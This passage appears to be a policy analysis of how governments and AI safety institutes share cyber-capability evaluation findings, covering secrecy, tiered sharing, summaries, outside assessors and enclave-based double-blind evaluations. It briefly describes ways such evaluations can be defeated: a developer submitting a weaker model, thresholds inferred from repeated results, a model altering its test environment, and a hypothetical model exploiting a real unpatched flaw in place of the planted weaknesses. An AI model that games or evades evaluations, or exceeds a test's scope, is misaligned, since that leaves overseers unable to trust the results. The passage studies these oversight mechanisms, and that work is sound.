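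Both groups review evidence that already exists, and neither can make a government or company disclose a test. They can use UK AISI's published scores, CAISI's public reports, developers' own reports and academic studies. An expert with a security clearance may have seen more, but couldn't cite it, because readers must be able to check the report's sources. Neither group can therefore use the NSA's classified benchmark. The UN panel's limited remit may also discourage it from examining tests run by a defence department.

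The safety report's 2026 edition was out of date on long cyberattacks within two months, when UK AISI reported that a model had finished the institute's 32-step cyber range. Timing explains this better than secrecy does, because Anthropic didn't announce the model until April. UK AISI also had a faster estimate of cyber progress by February but didn't publish it until May, and that estimate may also have come too late for the report. No known case shows that a secret result would have changed one of the report's conclusions.

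Selective publication could still distort what the panels see. After officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments in June 2026, its next known cyber assessment was of a Chinese model. If governments publish more about foreign or open models than about their own country's closed ones, a review of the public evidence will give a poor picture of which models are most capable. The panels could warn readers about this gap, but they couldn't measure it.

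### What researchers said was holding them back

The Paris Peace Forum's July 2026 white paper is one of the few attempts to ask researchers directly what limits work on AI cyber risk. The Forum and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, beginning with a roundtable in Paris that February. The white paper names five obstacles:

- AI safety researchers and cybersecurity specialists don't model threats in the same way.
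- Other teams can't reproduce many evaluations, and there is no agreed standard for adequate evidence.
- Developers can grant or withdraw access to models and data as they choose.
- Realistic tests need a lot of computing power, so an evaluator with a small budget may underestimate a model.
- Few people combine the necessary skills, and well-resourced laboratories can pay them more.

Government secrecy isn't on the list. It may make it harder to reproduce tests and get access, but the white paper presents these mainly as problems of standards, funding and developers' discretion. An independent researcher in Switzerland said that the field broadly knew what to study, but lacked a "shared, governed substrate" for doing so safely and at scale.

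The consultation is weak evidence that secrecy is unimportant. Its subject was research funding, so participants had reason to talk about money and careers. It quotes them anonymously and doesn't say how many took part, so readers can't tell how common each view was. People outside government may also be unaware of classified results that nobody mentions to them, whereas they would notice a developer refusing them access.

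The Forum also has an interest in the answer, because it is setting up a programme to bring researchers and funders together. But Adan and colleagues found similar obstacles using a different method. All twelve African evaluation projects in their study ran on time-limited resources such as grants and free computing credits.

### Is secrecy the main obstacle?

Secrecy can't explain how the network's members divided the work in the cyber part of the July 2025 exercise, because anyone could obtain both the models and the tasks. Only the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the models, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The reason must have been staff, equipment or a simple agreement to share out the tasks.

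Computing costs probably explain less of it than one might expect. Ten attempts at each of the 119 tasks, at up to 2.5 million tokens each, would use up to about 3 billion tokens, or roughly $2,500 per model at the price UK AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Running an open model on one's own hardware costs a different amount, and repeating the test with many settings multiplies the cost, but a national institute could probably afford one round. Finding people who can set up the tests and recognise a faulty result is harder. France's institute treats shortages of time, computing, access and expertise as normal, and advises evaluators to start with light tests and run more thorough ones only if these find something.

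UK AISI had the staff, tests and computing power to examine Mythos 5.1, but couldn't because it had lost access to the model. The restriction applied to the model rather than to evaluation results, and according to press reports it came from a private request by the US government. If CAISI had shared its own findings on the model with Britain, the British testers would have lost much less.

Developers' confidentiality terms could also keep institutes from sharing findings, even when nothing is classified. An institute that tests an unreleased model usually promises to protect the company's information, and passing a finding to nine other members could break that promise. One of the nine is the EU AI Office, which can fine developers, so a company might object to sharing a weakness with the Network even if it trusted every other member. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens because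 the agreements are mostly private. The July report withheld even the names of the models, although the February exercise had named those in its language part.

The members also want different things from the Network. The AI Office enforces a law, while the remit of Japan's institute has since June 2026 included protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. Writing common methods suits all of them and doesn't require sensitive results. The Network may therefore focus on methods by choice, not because secrecy has forced it to.

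American politics explains some of the gaps. The United States chaired the Network at first but took no part in the July 2025 exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no stated reason. The testers still used an American version of Cybench because CAISI had published it. But the United States hasn't left the Network. NIST published the Network's list of practices in February 2026, and UK AISI still counted the country as a member in July. American officials have continued to work on methods with the Network while keeping the most sensitive results out of it.

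The main constraint therefore differs between members. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power. If the United States declassified all its cyber results, Kenya could read them but might still be unable to repeat any of the tests. UK AISI and the EU AI Office could use a transcript or a test environment immediately, so secrecy limits them more.

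## Can a finding be shared without its sensitive parts?

A finding can often be shared without its sensitive parts. A partner may only need the main judgement and the test conditions, while most of the danger is in the transcripts, the elicitation method or the details of an unpatched flaw. But the finding becomes harder for the reader to check as the government removes more of it.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

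Thurnherr proposed a framework in 2025 for deciding what the British and American institutes should share with the International Network. It starts from information that would be useful to share and applies two tests:

1. Could the information be sensitive or proprietary?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research into AI capabilities or increase national security risks?

Each of the two questions can be answered no, unclear or yes. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either is yes, the institute withholds it from the Network for now, though it might still share it with a trusted ally. Any other combination requires a case-by-case decision.

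| Tier | Default | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share with the Network | Evaluation standards, testing software, risk management standards, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, early research, capability forecasts, and evaluation results shared after a model's release |
| "High Trust" | Keep from the Network | Pre-deployment results shared before release, early access to models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

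A pre-deployment score therefore moves from the high-trust tier to the gray area on the day the developer releases the model.

The main difficulty for cyber evaluations is that the framework treats "evaluation results" as one category. Thurnherr acknowledged that the categories were too broad and that results on some topics might be much more sensitive than others. If an institute applies the two tests to each part of a cyber result, the headline judgement on a released model passes easily, but a transcript of a working attack on real software fails the second test even if the model has been released.

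The framework also leaves out three problems that Thurnherr mentioned. Preparing information to share takes staff time. Institutes that share everything may all adopt the same mistaken method. An institute may also find it harder to correct a strategy once several partners have adopted it.

Thurnherr expected the framework to need frequent changes, and several events in 2026 gave reasons to change it. The framework assumes the American institute can decide what to share, but Executive Order 14409 gave security agencies the lead in cyber testing. It also treats Britain and the United States as similarly privileged, which was no longer true when UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. Since August, the EU AI Office has been able to fine developers, which gives them more reason to call a weakness proprietary.

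### Summaries and pass marks

Officials make a sanitised summary by removing the details that could cause harm from the full finding, then share it with a wider group. American intelligence agencies do something similar when they add a "tearline" to a secret report and put a less sensitive version of its substance below the line.

The Canadian advice from ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it. It also suggests that evaluators who keep a dataset secret can explain how they built and checked it, describe its contents in general terms and perhaps add invented examples.

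Some of the most useful facts in a finding are harmless to share. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87 may therefore be no better. Leaving the interval out of a summary could mislead a minister without making anyone safer.

An accurate summary can also mislead. For example, reporting only that Claude Mythos Preview failed on the industrial range would have misled readers. Readers of a summary can't tell whether a missing detail would have changed their minds. An independent person who has read both the summary and the full version could tell them. Charnock and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for evaluators working inside AI companies.

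A government can go further and report only whether a model passed a threshold. This may be enough for a bank regulator that has already decided what to do if a model passes, but it leaves out how close the score was, which the regulator would need in order to allow for luck. If the threshold is five successes in ten attempts, a model with a long-run success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of reaching it, and a model with a rate of 60% has a 17% chance of missing it.

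Repeated answers can also reveal a secret threshold. If a developer could submit a model of any ability and knew each model's score on a similar public test, every answer would halve the range in which the threshold could lie. Five answers would narrow that range from 100 points to about 3. In practice the leak would be slower, because developers have few models to submit and no public test ranks models exactly as the secret one does.

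### Waiting until the danger has passed

A government can also share the whole finding later. This works best for unpatched vulnerabilities, since the details are of little use to attackers once the vendor has issued a fix and most users have installed it. It also works for weaknesses in safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the institute's specialists look for weaknesses with Anthropic and OpenAI, which later published accounts of the work.

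A score becomes less useful when its release is delayed. In early 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months. If a government holds back a score for that long, readers can still learn something about the old model from it, but little about the current threat.

The event that ends the delay may never happen. Some vendors don't fix old products, and a developer may cancel a release. A government can also set a review date, so that an official must decide again even if the event hasn't happened.

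### Sharing the test instead of the result

An institute can keep its result private and give a partner a procedure, testing software or a set of tasks to run the test itself. Most of these materials fall into Thurnherr's top tier, and UK AISI already offers its Inspect software to anyone. The Network has also mostly taken this approach in its guidance.

However, a partner without early access to the model must wait for its release and then test a version with the safeguards on. The method may also be sensitive if it includes elicitation techniques, which is why Thurnherr placed detailed methods in the gray area and evaluation standards in the top tier.

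The institute can avoid revealing a secret technique by writing substitute tasks that need similar skills but use only publicly known methods. The substitutes may be easier than the originals, which the institute can check by running several released models on both sets. If the models rank in the same order on both, with similar gaps between their scores, the substitutes are a reasonable guide to performance on the originals. A new kind of model could still do well on one set and badly on the other.

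### Cleared testers in one building

Several governments could send staff with security clearance to a secure facility to test a model together, using each country's secret tests. They would release a judgement signed by all the testers but keep the transcripts in the facility. Each government would then have someone it trusts who had seen the evidence, which no written summary can provide.

The testers might be unable to explain their judgement when they got home, because under originator control any government that supplied a test could stop the others from describing it. The host country could also exclude foreign testers. An order like the US export directive of June 2026 would shut them out of an American facility immediately. Small states may have no experts with security clearance to send.

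British and American institutes have run joint tests, but there is no public record of several governments testing a model's cyber abilities together in a classified facility.

### Outside assessors

An outside assessor could examine the model and the secret standard, then report to the officials who decide. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed such a system for the classified American process. The Defense Department would choose assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, independent organisations that do long-term research for the government. The federation named four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services, already works this way.

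The federation mainly argues that these centres don't depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They also have secure facilities and technical staff, so the additional cost would be manageable. But several of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose judgement they were meant to check than of the companies.

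The proposal would make the American finding more reliable but not necessarily easier to share. An assessor's report that revealed the contents of a classified benchmark would itself be classified. An allied government might learn that a competent outsider agreed with the NSA, which would have some value, but it would still need American permission to read the assessor's reasoning.

An older plan let developers choose whether to share their results. Before the American institute changed its name, Scale AI offered in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* to test models with methods it would develop with the institute. A developer could take the test once and share the result with the global network of institutes "if desired". This would save repeated work, but a developer could keep a bad result to itself. Scale AI listed mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible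 subjects, so the plan may not have covered cyberattacks.

A private assessor may also hesitate to upset the company that gives it access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that outside evaluators face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest, with no uniform rules to protect them. The article appeared as six large technology companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

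### Keeping both the test and the model secret

The methods so far all require one party to see another's sensitive material. Privacy-preserving evaluation is meant to avoid this. The tester keeps its questions secret, the developer keeps its model secret, and both can see an output they agreed on in advance.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, defined a mutual privacy problem as one in which the model's owner and the evaluator each want some information that the other wants to hide. In a cyber evaluation, the evaluator wants a version of the model without safeguards, which the owner has good reason to protect. The owner may want to see the questions, but these could contain information that matters for national security.

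One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that even the company operating the machine can't look into. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign statements about what it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties can use an enclave to test a model:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
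2. The chip computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the software it has loaded and signs it. Each party checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software it trusts.
3. If necessary, the parties exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that fits the other's.
4. The developer uploads its model and the tester uploads its questions, both through encrypted connections. The enclave encrypts its memory with a temporary key that exists only while it runs.
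5. Each party reviews the other's code. A party can black out secret passages if a program confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the output to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The system still requires trust. The chip maker and the cloud company could together break the secrecy, and so could someone who found a flaw in the chip or the software. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes another prototype, mentions several known kinds of attack on enclaves.

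Cryptographic protocols depend less on the chip than enclaves do. In secure multi-party computation, the parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's data. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. Both need far more computing power than an enclave, which has so far made them impractical for the largest models.

### What OpenMined and its partners have run

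OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, develops PySyft, the software that managed the best-known trials.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | UK AISI | The non-profit AVERI, then Singapore's AI institute |
| Model's owner | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Model | GPT-2, a small public model, as a stand-in | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Private prompts, number not published |
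| Hardware | Nvidia H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud | One Nvidia H100 enclave on Google's cloud |
| Time | 28 minutes 3 seconds | Not published |
| Price | Not published | Not published |

The 2024 pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, and it involved no real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute 11 seconds. The other 96% of the time went on writing and approving the evaluation, with everyone on the same call. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the tester could see the structure of the model. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give a less precise figure of under two hours for the run.

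CAISI made its own agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on testing AI systems when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, and listed national security among the possible reasons. The announcement reports no test, and the application it mentions is measuring AI's effect on work and productivity. It is therefore evidence that CAISI is interested in the method, but not that it has used the method for a cyber evaluation.

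The pilots that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 were the first to protect real secrets on both sides, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Google couldn't see the testers' prompts or the model's answers, and the testers couldn't see the model's weights. AVERI used prompts about several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

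Isaac, Messing and Lum wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that the method becomes particularly important for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or by governments. The pilots were a long way from such a test. In them, a small model answered questions and had its answers judged, whereas in a cyber range a model attacks a simulated network. An enclave for a cyber range test would also have to contain the network or connect to it securely. The largest models also need many chips, and Trask and colleagues warned after the 2024 pilot that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about the model.

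Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the secrecy of the 2026 pilots. Google's model used proprietary components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code and agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to vouch for the enclave, although the design was meant to free AVERI from relying on Google's word. The parties could reduce this problem by renting a machine from another company, as in the 2024 pilot.

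The amount of extra computing required is also uncertain. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, but they took that figure from Nvidia, which makes the chip. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, reported that the policy group Pour Demain had measured 33% to 38% for tests of a model's internal workings while it runs. Trask and colleagues considered computing a smaller obstacle than legal agreements and code review.

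### What an enclave can't prove

An enclave can prove which software ran, but not that the software was a good test. It would have certified a run of the five biology questions of 2024 just as it would a run of a complete cyber range. Encryption also doesn't make it easier to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR is very difficult.

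The enclave also cannot show that the elicitation was adequate. If the model scores zero because the testers wrote a poor scaffold, the enclave will certify the zero. Normally, a second institute would read the transcripts to look for faults or cheating. Nobody can do this if only a score leaves the enclave, and if the transcripts leave too, they need the same protection as before. The parties could let a trusted reviewer see the transcripts, but they would then be relying on a person again.

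A developer could also submit a weaker model than the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues suggested giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about the model. Testers could then compare the tested model's identifier with the public version's, if the developer could reliably show which version its customers were using. Beers and Toner listed protection against swapped models among OpenMined's possible future features.

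Even an output both sides approved can reveal too much. Suppose a tester allows a partner to see only total scores on a secret set of 40 tasks, and the model solves 12. The tester then removes one task and reruns the rest, and the model solves 11 of 39. If the model behaves the same way both times, the partner can work out that it solved the removed task. Adding random noise to the scores would hide this, but with so few tasks the noise might also hide the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

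Trask and colleagues speculated that enclaves could make cyber tests safer, because a model that altered its test environment would change the fingerprint, which would halt the machine. Nobody has shown this in practice. They say the chip fingerprints each layer of software as it loads, so it isn't clear how it would detect a later change.

An enclave also doesn't give anyone the right to run a test. Beers and Toner noted that in OpenMined's deployments up to 2025, the model's owner could refuse any question, and suggested legislation for cases where the owner refuses. A government could also classify the output as soon as it received it.

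### One finding in three versions

In a hypothetical case, an AI institute in country A tests a model a month before its release, with the safeguards off. The model takes over a simulated company network in 4 of 10 attempts, each limited to 50 million tokens. With a simpler scaffold, it had succeeded in only 1 of 10. In one successful attempt, it exploits a real, unpatched flaw in a commercial program on the network instead of the weaknesses the testers planted.

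The institute tells the vendor about the flaw and the developer about the test, then writes three versions of the finding. Ally B gets the first within days. Before release, the result falls in Thurnherr's high-trust tier, so the Network and the public wait a month.

| Part of the finding | Ally B | The International Network | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline judgement | Included | Included | Included |
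| Score | 4 of 10, and 1 of 10 with the simpler scaffold | 4 of 10, with a 95% interval of 17% to 69% | The same as for the Network |
| Test conditions | All of them | Model version, token limit, safeguards and grading method | Model version, token limit and safeguards |
| Task-level results | Every step | The stage at which most attempts failed | Withheld |
| Transcripts | Nine now, the tenth after the fix | Withheld | Withheld |
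| Elicitation method | Included | A statement that the scaffold made a large difference | Withheld |
| Test environment | Supervised access | Substitute tasks | Withheld |
| Unpatched flaw | The program's name and how to protect it for now | A notice that one item is withheld until a fix | The same notice |

The Network's version leaves out the list of programs on the simulated network, because an attacker could combine a list of a dozen programs with the notice about a withheld item to work out where to look. Country A also takes a risk with B, because B's intelligence service might want to use the flaw before the vendor fixes it.

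B can regrade nine of the attempts and look for cheating. If the developer gives B the model, B can also repeat the test and see how much the scaffold contributed. B can't tell whether A made only ten attempts or picked ten out of thirty, unless A's logs come from a system that A couldn't alter. B also can't confirm that the developer will release the same version. If country C runs the vulnerable program, B can't warn C without A's consent.

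The other members of the Network can compare A's test conditions with their own and try the substitute tasks on the released model. A low score wouldn't contradict A's result of 4 out of 10, because the released model has its safeguards on, so the other members have to take that result on trust.

A hospital's security team can compare the score with A's earlier results on the same network and decide whether to speed up its patching. Independent researchers can buy access to the model and see roughly how capable it is, but neither they nor the hospital can check the score. They can check the notice, because A's stated reason for withholding the flaw no longer applies once the vendor issues a fix, and readers can then see whether A publishes what it withheld.
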